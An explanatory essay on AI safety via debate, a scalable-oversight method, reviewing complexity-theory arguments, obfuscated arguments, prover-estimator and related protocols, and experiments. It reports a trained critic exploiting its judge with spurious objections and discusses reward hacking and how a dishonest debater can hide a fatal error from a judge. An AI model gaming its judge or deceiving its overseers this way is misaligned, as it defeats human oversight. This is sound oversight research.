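# Does AI debate help more on harder tasks, and do results from small tasks hold for frontier systems?

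## What debate is, and what it would mean for its advantage to grow

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two models argue against each other before a judge, who may be a human or a weaker model. The judge's verdict decides which model earns the reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks that are too complicated for a person to judge directly. This is part of a wider problem called scalable oversight, which is how to supervise systems that know more, or reason better, than their supervisors. Ordinary training on human preferences assumes that people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Debate is for cases where they can't, and it gives a second model a reason to point out what is wrong. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

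In the paper's example, a person asks where to go on vacation, and the proposer, the model that offers a solution, answers Alaska. This answer is hard to assess because a better destination may exist. The critic, the model that attacks the solution, replies that Bali is better. The judge leans towards the critic because Bali sounds warmer. The proposer then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not considered this, and Alaska looks right again until the critic answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the proposer has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, the critic wins.

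The game is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by letting the other's false claim stand. The debaters follow a single line of argument down to a fact that the judge can assess, and a debater who abandons that line loses. The judge therefore hears very little, and nothing about the beaches, the temperatures or the merits of Hawaii. Debate depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question.

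*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of debate, in which one model plays both parts. As proposer, it writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. As critic, it writes an objection of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

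### Two uses of debate, and a different method with the same name

In training, the model learns from those rewards, over many debates, to give answers that hold up under criticism, while the judge usually stays fixed. After training, the model can answer users' questions without a debate. Debate can also be used without changing the models. Someone with a question has two models argue about the answer, reads the exchange, and then decides.

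Many experiments test debate between models that were not trained to debate, as an easier substitute for testing debate as a training method. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this explicitly in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and noted that the theory behind debate offers guarantees only for debaters whose training has converged. Results from models that were never trained to win debates are weak evidence of what they would learn to do in order to win.

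Collaborative multi-agent debate has no weaker judge and no winner. It goes back to Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, where three copies of a model answered a question separately, read each other's answers and revised their own until they converged. According to Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, debate for oversight is meant to help a judge assess answers that the judge may be unable to produce or verify, while collaborative debate is meant to improve the group's joint output.

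The distinction matters because the collaborative method has a disappointing record, and readers can easily assume the same of the adversarial one. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested collaborative debate on 23 small open models and compared it with a majority vote over nine independent answers, given the same budget. Debate averaged 84.4% and the vote 84.8%, and debate used 3.4 times as many tokens. This is evidence about pooling the opinions of equals and does not bear on whether an opponent helps a weaker judge.

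### What debate has to beat

Any claim that debate helps is a claim about a difference, and the size of the difference depends on the alternative.

| Baseline | How it works | What a lead for debate would show |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge answers without help | The exchange adds something to what the judge already knows |
| Consultancy | One model argues for an answer that chance has assigned to it, right half the time | Hearing both sides beats hearing one side that is often wrong |
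| Open consultancy | One model argues for the answer it prefers | A critic adds something even when nobody has to lie |
| Direct preference training | A model trains on a judge's ratings or comparisons of its answers | An opponent makes the training signal better |
| RLVR | An automatic check against the true answer supplies the reward | Debate would not normally lead: this is the ceiling |

When no answer key exists, developers mostly use direct preference training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses ratings from people, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings from a model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) requires an answer key. There is little reason to use debate when an answer key exists, so in debate experiments RLVR mostly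 shows how much a perfect judge would have achieved.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge can question a single expert but cannot trust what it says. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a similar position. But consultancy with assigned sides is easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and nobody contradicts it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat this version on every task, but still called it a weak baseline. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, instead use open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend, because it is a fairer test. They also run a simpler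 version in which the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer.

The choice of baseline can change the measured advantage of debate within one experiment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who went through a consultancy instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Debate's advantage was 16 points over the judges' own earlier answers, but 9 points over the consultancy group's final accuracy.

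### Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is right. Proposer accuracy is how often the trained model's own answer is right, regardless of the verdict. Judge accuracy matters to someone who uses debate to settle a question, while proposer accuracy matters to someone who trains a model with debate and then deploys it without a judge.

Debate can train a proposer to give right answers even when the judge's verdicts are unreliable. Suppose a proposer answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the critic has learned to persuade the judge to reject nearly everything. The judge accepts 32 of the 80 right answers and 2 of the 20 wrong ones, so its verdict is correct 50 times in 100, no better than chance. Yet a right answer wins 40% of the time and a wrong one 10%, so the reward still pushes the proposer towards right answers. Kenton and colleagues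 describe a concurrent training experiment with this pattern, in which the proposer became more accurate while the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

The reverse can also happen. If the proposer is right nine times in ten, a judge who accepts every answer will also be right nine times in ten, but will teach the proposer nothing. Some studies therefore avoid plain accuracy. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers. The 2026 training study uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

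Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, go further and argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure if the aim is to make models honest. They propose to score a protocol by how much better an honest agent does than a dishonest one. The experimenter runs the protocol twice, once with an agent arguing for the true answer and once with an agent arguing for the false one, and records how strongly the judge believes the agent each time:

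agent score difference = log(belief in the honest agent) − log(belief in the dishonest agent)

If the judge believes the honest agent with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to one, because they come from separate runs. If the judge accepts everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, which is the right score for a protocol that gives agents no reason to be honest.

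Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested debate on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, using a variant of the score that equals twice the plain difference between the two probabilities. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy 0.28 to 0.37. Debate therefore led consultancy by at least one point, but led the unaided judge by less than 0.2. The experiment was small, and the method assumes that current models, when told to lie, do so about as well as a model whose own goals led it to lie.

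### What "harder" can mean

A task is hard to solve if few can produce the answer unaided. Elasky and colleagues measure this by having each model attempt the task alone. One of their judges, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65% of a set of competitive programming problems, and another, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5% of the abstract grid puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

A task may instead be hard to check. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check, whereas a legal opinion may take nearly as long to check as to write. How hard a task is to solve is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. *Variation in Verification* (2025), a study of models that grade other models' answers, found that graders recognised correct answers less often as problems got harder. But it found no predictable link between a problem's difficulty and how often graders caught wrong answers. That depended on which model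 had made the mistake, as stronger models made errors that were harder to spot.

A task can also be hard because it is long. Every line of a five-hundred-line proof may be easy, yet one of them may be wrong. Length is why people worry about obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither debater can locate.

The capability gap, meaning how much stronger the debaters are than the judge on a given task, is different from all of these. The gap can widen while the task stays the same. Kenton and colleagues widened it by switching off their judge's private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, while leaving the mathematics unchanged. A task can also get harder without widening the gap, if the debaters' and judge's performance falls by the same amount. In practice, difficulty and the gap tend to increase together. Among the pairings that Elasky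 and colleagues tested, the debater outscored the judge by 9 to 13 percentage points on code and by 32 to 50 on the much harder grid puzzles. They acknowledge that their pairings cannot cleanly separate the critic's advantage over the judge from broader differences in capability.

### When a growing advantage is also a shrinking one

The debate advantage at a given difficulty is the result with debate minus the result with a stated baseline, on the same questions and with the same judge:

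advantage(d) = result with debate(d) − result with baseline(d)

The claim that debate helps more on harder tasks means that this quantity rises with d, but it leaves open how to measure a gain. The figures below are invented.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the baseline | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy with debate | 95% | 60% |
| Gain in percentage points | 5 | 10 |
| Share of errors removed | 5 of 10, a half | 10 of 50, a fifth |

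The advantage doubles when measured in points, but falls from a half to a fifth when measured as a share of errors removed. Both descriptions are correct, so someone could support either conclusion by reporting only the matching row.

Researchers in other fields have long dealt with this problem. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on neurodevelopmental disorders, warns that even the direction of an interaction between two factors can change with the scale of measurement. It recommends absolute differences for public health, where the number of people affected matters, and ratios for some questions about mechanism. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, asks researchers to fix the comparison, the population and the scale before they analyse anything. For debate, percentage points are the natural choice for measuring how many wrong answers a protocol prevents per hundred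 questions. The share of errors removed suits the question of how well the protocol catches the errors that occur. If debate did harm on easy questions and good on hard ones, its advantage would grow on either measure.

Real results have the same ambiguity. In the 2026 training study, peak accuracy was 72.6% with RLAIF, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with RLVR, which served as the ceiling. Debate gained about 2 points over RLAIF, removed about 8% of its errors, and closed 45% of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR, which is the figure given in the abstract.

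There are three views on how debate's advantage changes as tasks become more complex. The first, which goes back to Irving and colleagues' argument from complexity theory, is that the advantage grows, because debaters can reduce a question far beyond the judge's ability to a small dispute the judge can settle. The second is that debate fails on complex tasks, because a long enough argument can hide an error that the honest debater cannot find or cannot make the judge see. The third, from Elasky and colleagues, is that complexity itself matters little, and that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge actually checks what the critic says.

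## The case that debate gains more on complex tasks

Irving and colleagues ordered tasks by how hard they are for people to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. They can't demonstrate a robot's backflip, but they can recognize a good one. On harder tasks, people may miss a flaw in an answer unless another model points it out. That criticism may itself be wrong, and then someone has to point that out too. Debate continues this process until the judge has heard enough to decide.

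On this view, debate helps more as tasks get harder because a judge working alone stays as limited as before, while stronger debaters can break a larger question into parts the judge can still assess. Irving described debate this way in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. Julian Michael, whose team introduced consultancy as a baseline, argued in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that people should use debate for hard tasks once models debate well enough. He also warned that his evidence came from a single domain.

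### NP, PSPACE and the theorem

The theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which classifies questions by how fast the work of answering them grows with their length. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Theorists roughly equate polynomial time with feasibility.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time procedure can check. For example, a correctly filled grid proves that a very large sudoku has a solution. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A winning plan has to cover every reply the opponent might make, so nobody knows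 how to write a short proof that one exists.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. They asked which questions the judge could settle after hearing a given number of statements.

| Statements before the verdict | What makes the answer "yes" | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge works out that it is | P (solvable in polynomial time) |
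| One, from a single model | Some statement satisfies the judge | NP |
| Two, from opposing models | Some statement satisfies the judge whatever the reply | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| A polynomial number, alternating | The proposer can win whatever the critic does | PSPACE |

A judge who checks a single model's answers directly can settle NP questions. With debate, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, provided both sides play optimally. Irving and colleagues concluded that, in theory, a system could be limited only by the models' capacity and the developers' ability to train them, and not by the supervision. Debate extends what the judge can settle only if PSPACE is larger than NP, which complexity theorists believe but have not proved.

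### How the proof works

The proof starts from a textbook result. For any PSPACE question q, there is a polynomial-time check H such that the answer is "yes" exactly when the following statement is true:

there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

This statement defines a game in which the proposer chooses a value for each "there is" and the critic chooses a value for each "for every". If the statement is true, the proposer always has a choice that keeps the rest of it true, whatever the critic does next. If it is false, the critic always has a choice that keeps it false. Once the debaters have chosen all the values, the judge runs H once to see who has won.

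Such a short game can settle the result of an enormous computation because each round halves the part in dispute. A computer with little memory can run for exponentially many steps, too many for anyone to check, but a snapshot of its memory at any moment is small. Suppose the proposer claims that a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps ends in "yes". The proposer writes down the snapshot at the halfway point. If the claim is false, at least one half of the run must contain an error, and the critic names a half that does. The proposer then gives the snapshot at the midpoint of that half, and they continue. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

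Irving and colleagues compare judging a debate to watching a game of Go. A novice can't tell which moves were good but can count the score at the end. If both players are strong, the result of one game is evidence about all the games they could have played.

### A list of a million numbers

The same halving works on a simpler dispute. A list contains 1,048,576 (2²⁰) numbers. All of them are 5, but the judge doesn't know this. The proposer claims a total that is 7 too high.

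When the critic objects, the proposer has to give a separate total for each half of the list. The two totals must add up to the original false total, or the judge would notice, so at least one of them must be wrong. The critic names a wrong one, and the proposer splits that half in two.

| Halvings so far | Numbers in dispute | Proposer's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 5,242,887 | 5,242,880 |
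| 1 | 524,288 | 2,621,447 | 2,621,440 |
| 2 | 262,144 | 1,310,727 | 1,310,720 |
| 20 | 1 | 12 | 5 |

After 20 halvings, the proposer claims that a single number in the list is 12. The judge looks it up and finds a 5, so the critic wins. The judge has done 20 additions and read one number from the list, whereas checking the total directly would have taken more than a million additions. Doubling the list would double that work but add only one step to the debate. Debate therefore saves more work as tasks get longer, which is the main argument that it helps more on complex tasks.

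The example assumes that the honest debater knows every partial sum. A critic who knew only that the total was wrong would have to guess which half to challenge. If only one half is wrong each time, the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is one in 1,048,576. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that the 2018 theorem depends on this knowledge, and call this dependence a serious obstacle for debaters with limited computing power. They also prove that when human judgement is the only source of truth, the number of checks needed to catch a liar grows as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels in the argument and ρ measures how easily errors in the parts can overturn the whole. In the sum, ρ is 2, because one wrong half is enough to make the total wrong. With 20 levels, the number of checks grows to 2²⁰, which is the length of the list, so a critic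 who has to guess saves the judge no work.

The example also assumes that the judge never errs on the last step. Occasional random slips would do limited damage, because the judge has so few steps to check. But if the judge always misreads one particular number, a dishonest proposer can hide an error there and win every time. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists systematic human error as a major unsolved problem for debate.

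### When the debaters have limited computing power

The requirement that debaters know every partial sum is easy to meet when the task is adding a million numbers, which a computer does in an instant. It is much harder to meet in an example that Irving and colleagues used, counting all the primes below 2ⁿ. The debaters can again halve the range until the judge has a single number to test, but the best counting method that the paper cites takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. For n = 1,000 that is 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, which no debater could carry out, so a debater might not know which half of the range contained the false count.

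Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, not much more than solving the problem requires, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge also needs very little human judgement, which the protocols treat as a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. The debaters predict its answers from what they have learned, so only the judge's own questions take up people's time.

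In one of the protocols from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the proposer writes out the entire computation and the critic gives the location of one alleged mistake. The judge checks only that location. The judge can also question separate copies of each debater, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent. For any polynomial-time computation, the number of human judgements does not grow with the computation's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of training a model to write legal contracts, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. Under their protocol, a human rater would see a few sentences from each contract, however long it was.

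People don't always agree, so a second version allows for uncertain judgements. Suppose a model is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. The proposer estimates a 75% chance that a person would call a certain study flawed, and the critic disputes this. Human raters then judge the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of K, a measure of how much small shifts in people's judgements could change the final answer. When the answer is very sensitive to every step, K can be so large that the protocol saves nothing.

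Lightening the honest debater's workload limits these guarantees to arguments that a patient person could have checked from beginning to end. They exclude the exponentially long computations that made the PSPACE result striking. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether some protocol could cover more while keeping the honest debater's work manageable. The main obstacle is obfuscated arguments, which a liar can easily produce but an honest opponent can't efficiently refute.

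### Why the theorem needs two debaters

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time judge can settle any PSPACE question by interrogating a single untrusted machine, so a second debater is not always necessary. In this result, known as IP = PSPACE, the judge's questions exploit the mathematical structure of the computation, and human judgement offers no such structure. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the debate theorem, unlike the single-machine theorem, still holds when a computation consults a black box.

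Chen and colleagues then recover part of what was lost for tasks where the final answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong. On these tasks, a judge can check a sample of the judgements and needs only a single model. They think many real tasks could have this property, for instance if several people answered each question and the majority decided. On such tasks, debate's theoretical lead over questioning a single model is smaller than the comparison between NP and PSPACE suggests. Chen and colleagues also doubt debate's assumptions that the debaters are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

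### How much the judge has to read

Because a long debate transcript takes time to read, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduced debate query complexity. This is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays its best. The debate itself can be any length.

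Their main technique again has the critic point to a mistake. Any computation of this kind can run on a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of all s gates. The critic names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's address, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs:

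bits read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

Doubling the size of the computation therefore adds only one bit to what the judge must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this technique to prove that reading a logarithmic number of bits is enough for every question that debate can efficiently decide.

They estimate that the judge would need to read around 20 bits to decide a question of a million bits. That is close to the minimum for any question whose answer depends on all of its bits, and harder computations can require more. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the formula would give about 43 bits. That is still very little to read, but a bit in a circuit is much easier to assess than a sentence in an argument, which may make sense only in context. The results also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would scale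 the same way.

### From the theorem to a forecast

The theorem concerns which questions a judge can settle in principle when both debaters play perfectly. Debate's advantage also depends on how well real debaters play and how badly the baseline does. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

As the list of numbers gets longer, debate saves the judge more labour, but the gain in accuracy can stay the same. Suppose a judge has time to read 1,000 numbers and must decide whether a claimed total is right, and that half of such claims are wrong by a small amount. The judge needs no help with lists of up to 1,000 numbers, but can only guess on longer ones and would be right half the time. Perfect debate would then lead by 50 percentage points, whether the list had two thousand numbers or two billion.

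An imperfect critic reduces the gain. If the critic picked the wrong half of the list 3% of the time, and one mistake lost the debate, debate would lead by about 37 points on a list of 1,024 numbers, 27 points on a list of a million and 20 points on a list of a billion. The advantage would appear when the task became too large for the judge to handle alone, then decline as longer debates gave the critic more chances to make a mistake. These figures are invented, but they are consistent with the theorem, so we can't infer from the theorem whether measured gains will keep rising.

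Many disputes are also harder to divide than a sum. Irving and colleagues noted that narrowing a debate to one consideration works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work in general. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a model in which the debaters reveal facts to a judge who ignores that they may have chosen those facts strategically. If the answer is "yes" only when all K facts are true, the debate may need K rounds. Doubling the number of facts then doubles the length of the debate, and the benefit of halving disappears.

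In the 2018 paper's one small experiment, a judge model had to identify a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels, and two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, accuracy rose from 59.4% for randomly chosen pixels to 88.9% with debate. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Debate's gain was larger when the judge saw less, at 37 points with four pixels and 29.5 with six, but debate removed almost the same share of errors in both cases (71% and 73%). The debaters searched through possible moves using the judge itself, so their play was close to the optimal play that the theorem assumes. The experiment made the task harder by hiding information from the judge, and did not test longer or more difficult reasoning.

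Experiments on current models can also miss the advantage that the theory describes. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide whether the proposer's final answer was correct, regardless of the reasoning. A critic might expose a faulty step, but the answer could still be right, so the judge might have to solve the problem independently, which is much harder than checking one step. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that a test task can be simple enough for ordinary human feedback or too complex for current debaters.

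## The case that complex tasks let false arguments win

Splitting a dispute in half works only if the honest debater can tell which half contains the error. In 2020 experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument in which nobody could tell where the error was.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe their aim as finding rules that let non-experts get correct answers from experts. Pairs of debaters argued over physics puzzles, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges had to be careful readers who knew little physics, so the team accepted only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

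Free-form debates went badly because the dishonest debater avoided precise answers, used ambiguous words and chose their meaning later, or made several true statements that together misled the judge. The team changed the rules to block each tactic. Debaters had to break their case into separate claims, and the debate then pursued one of them. A debater could also question an opponent's teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate, which exposed changes in the opponent's story.

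Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied, and they still had no fix for it.

### Knowing that an argument is wrong without finding the error

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers built to be hard to factor. The honest debater runs a standard test showing that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater says that it has no factor below some value X and none above X, and picks X so that a factor is equally likely on either side. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could factor the number by repeating the process on smaller and smaller ranges.

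The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the proof that the test works, claiming that one of its steps must be wrong but that nobody knows which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the judge might learn that checking the proof is far easier than factoring the number. The judge had no such clue in the physics arguments. An expert may reject a conclusion because of experience with many similar problems. That is a good reason, but it does not identify the faulty step and is hard to explain to a layperson.

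One simple way to build such an argument for a false claim F is to choose a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then assert both that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false, so an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true cannot tell which. The debater can then split each assertion the same way, using a new statement that is equally uncertain. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, one of which is false.

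Honest arguments can look much like false ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote honest arguments for two of the physics problems, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written down. At the ends of the branches, the probabilities the two sides gave differed by at most a few percentage points, such as 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side. The judge sees a long argument whether it is honest or false, and one debater says that an error somewhere is unlikely while the other says that it is likely.

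This evidence comes from a small set of physics problems, and the team did not systematically test whether other experts could find the errors. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify arguments far too long for anyone to write down. They still concluded from this evidence that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough to search, or robust enough that a few errors would not overturn it. In terms of complexity theory, this reduces what debate can verify from PSPACE and beyond to MA, a class close to NP.

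### A thousand steps and one error

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and one is wrong. A critic who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. Checking 20 different steps raises the chance to 2%, and checking 500 raises it to 50%.

If the critic can't find the error, the debaters can only argue about how likely an error is. The table shows the chance that the whole argument is right, assuming errors in different steps are independent.

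| Chance that each step is right | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If an argument has 1,000 steps, a judge who thinks each step is 99.9% likely to be right should reject the conclusion, while one who thinks each is 99.99% likely to be right should accept it. Nobody can tell those two figures apart by intuition, and measuring the difference would take several thousand checks, which is more work than reading the whole argument.

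The table also shows why longer tasks are a problem, since the accuracy per step that makes a 100-step argument trustworthy leaves a 10,000-step argument almost worthless. This applies only if every step has to be right, and the attempts to rescue debate start from that condition.

### Prover-estimator debate

One solution is to write out the whole argument, as doubly-efficient debate requires, but then the debaters must do work in proportion to its full length. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the step-by-step narrowing and remove the critic's duty to find the error. The proposer becomes a "prover" and the critic an "estimator", which only has to say how likely each claim is. A debate goes as follows:

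1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more the estimator agrees.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. It then divides the question into a few subclaims, with an agreed rule for combining their answers.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, and can say how they depend on one another, for example that exactly one of them is false.
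4. The estimator's new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If this differs from the earlier estimate in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with higher stakes.
6. When a claim is simple enough, a human judges it, and the estimator's last probability is scored against that judgement.

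In the 1,000-step argument, the estimator might correctly give the conclusion a probability of zero but be unable to find the error. The prover divides the argument into ten blocks of 100 steps. The estimator assumes that exactly one block is wrong, so it gives each a 90% chance of being right. The prover picks a block and divides it into ten, and the estimator gives each part a 99% chance. After another division, each part is a single step with a 99.9% chance of being right, and a human checks one of them.

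If the prover doesn't know where the error is either, it can only guess. Suppose it says that 99.9% is too low. It gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, so on average it gains nothing. If the prover could locate the error, an estimator with similar abilities could find it too.

But an estimator can give exactly the same figures when all 1,000 steps are right. An honest prover then knows that the last step deserves 100% and gains 0.001, which is too little to train on. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable. Let ε be the largest chance that any one subclaim's answer is wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if, however the errors are distributed,

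chance that the combined answer is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

A conclusion that depends on all of q subclaims has a ρ of q, because one error placed at random always overturns it, while any given subclaim has only a 1 in q chance of being the wrong one. A conclusion that rests on accumulated evidence is much more stable. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. The verdict would reverse only if a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favour, were wrong. So ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

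The protocol comes with two guarantees, where d is the number of times that the debaters divide a claim:

average reward of an honest prover ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

average reward of any prover ≤ (share of its answers that are right)/ρ^(d+1) + η

The first guarantee holds against any estimator if the prover has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim. The second holds for some estimator that uses not much more computing power than the prover, and more computing power makes η smaller. Together they mean a prover trained to maximise its reward should end up answering almost all questions correctly. The second guarantee doesn't need stability. A prover with an unstable argument loses whether or not its answer is true, and developers can see from the low rewards that training has failed. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, likewise suggest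 that stability may be necessary for useful outputs but not for safety.

The guarantees hold only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's, so training has to let the estimator adapt fully to each version of the prover. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, and it constructs one using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. Ordinary training would have to find the estimator some other way, and at least one team has tried. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

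### The October 2026 protocol

Li and colleagues handle the same class of stable arguments with simpler rules. The proposer divides its claim into subclaims and answers each one. If the answers don't add up to the claim, the proposer loses. The critic then calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in the answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a claim a human can check.

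In the drug example, the critic picks at random from the studies that the proposer counts as favourable. If the proposer is lying about the majority, at least a quarter of those studies must be wrong or misreported, so the critic has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of them. In general, the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of following the lie in each round, so a debate with d rounds exposes it with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

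A single debate has only a small chance of catching a liar, but the debate can run many times. An honest proposer with a stable argument wins every debate, so one loss is enough to expose a liar. With 99 subclaims at each level, three levels and a ρ of 4, the chance of catching a liar in a single debate is at least 1 in 64, and 293 debates are enough to raise it to 99%. Checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims.

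The critic only has to follow how the argument fits together, not identify which subclaim is false. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate's guarantee holds only on average. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

Running the debate about ρᵈ times matches the minimum that Li and colleagues proved for any protocol that relies on human judgement alone. Their protocol is therefore "instance-optimal", meaning that it needs close to the minimum amount of checking for each question, not just for the worst ones. The proof compares two sets of human judgements that lead to opposite final answers but differ only on claims that a judge and critic would probably miss if they made fewer checks than the minimum. For the 1,000-step chain, being right 90% of the time takes at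 least 800 checks, even if an honest critic helps the judge and both can see the whole argument.

Clever rules therefore can't make up for unstable arguments as long as human judgement remains a black box, which Li and colleagues expect. They leave open whether a critic could benefit from knowing the limits of the proposer's abilities.

### Which tasks are stable

Stability is a property of an argument, and one task may allow several arguments. The proposer needs only one stable argument and can often make an argument more stable by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. The model could supply many tests, so that the conclusion that the code works remains probable even if the estimator doubts any single test. The same approach would not show that a program has no security hole, because one bad line can create one.

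Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that problems will fall into two groups. Mathematical proofs depend on every step, but a proof checker such as Lean can verify them without a human. Scientific claims that rest on many noisy observations might be stable enough for debate. Much work fits neither group, including legal contracts, engineering designs and long plans, where one mistake can matter and no automatic checker exists.

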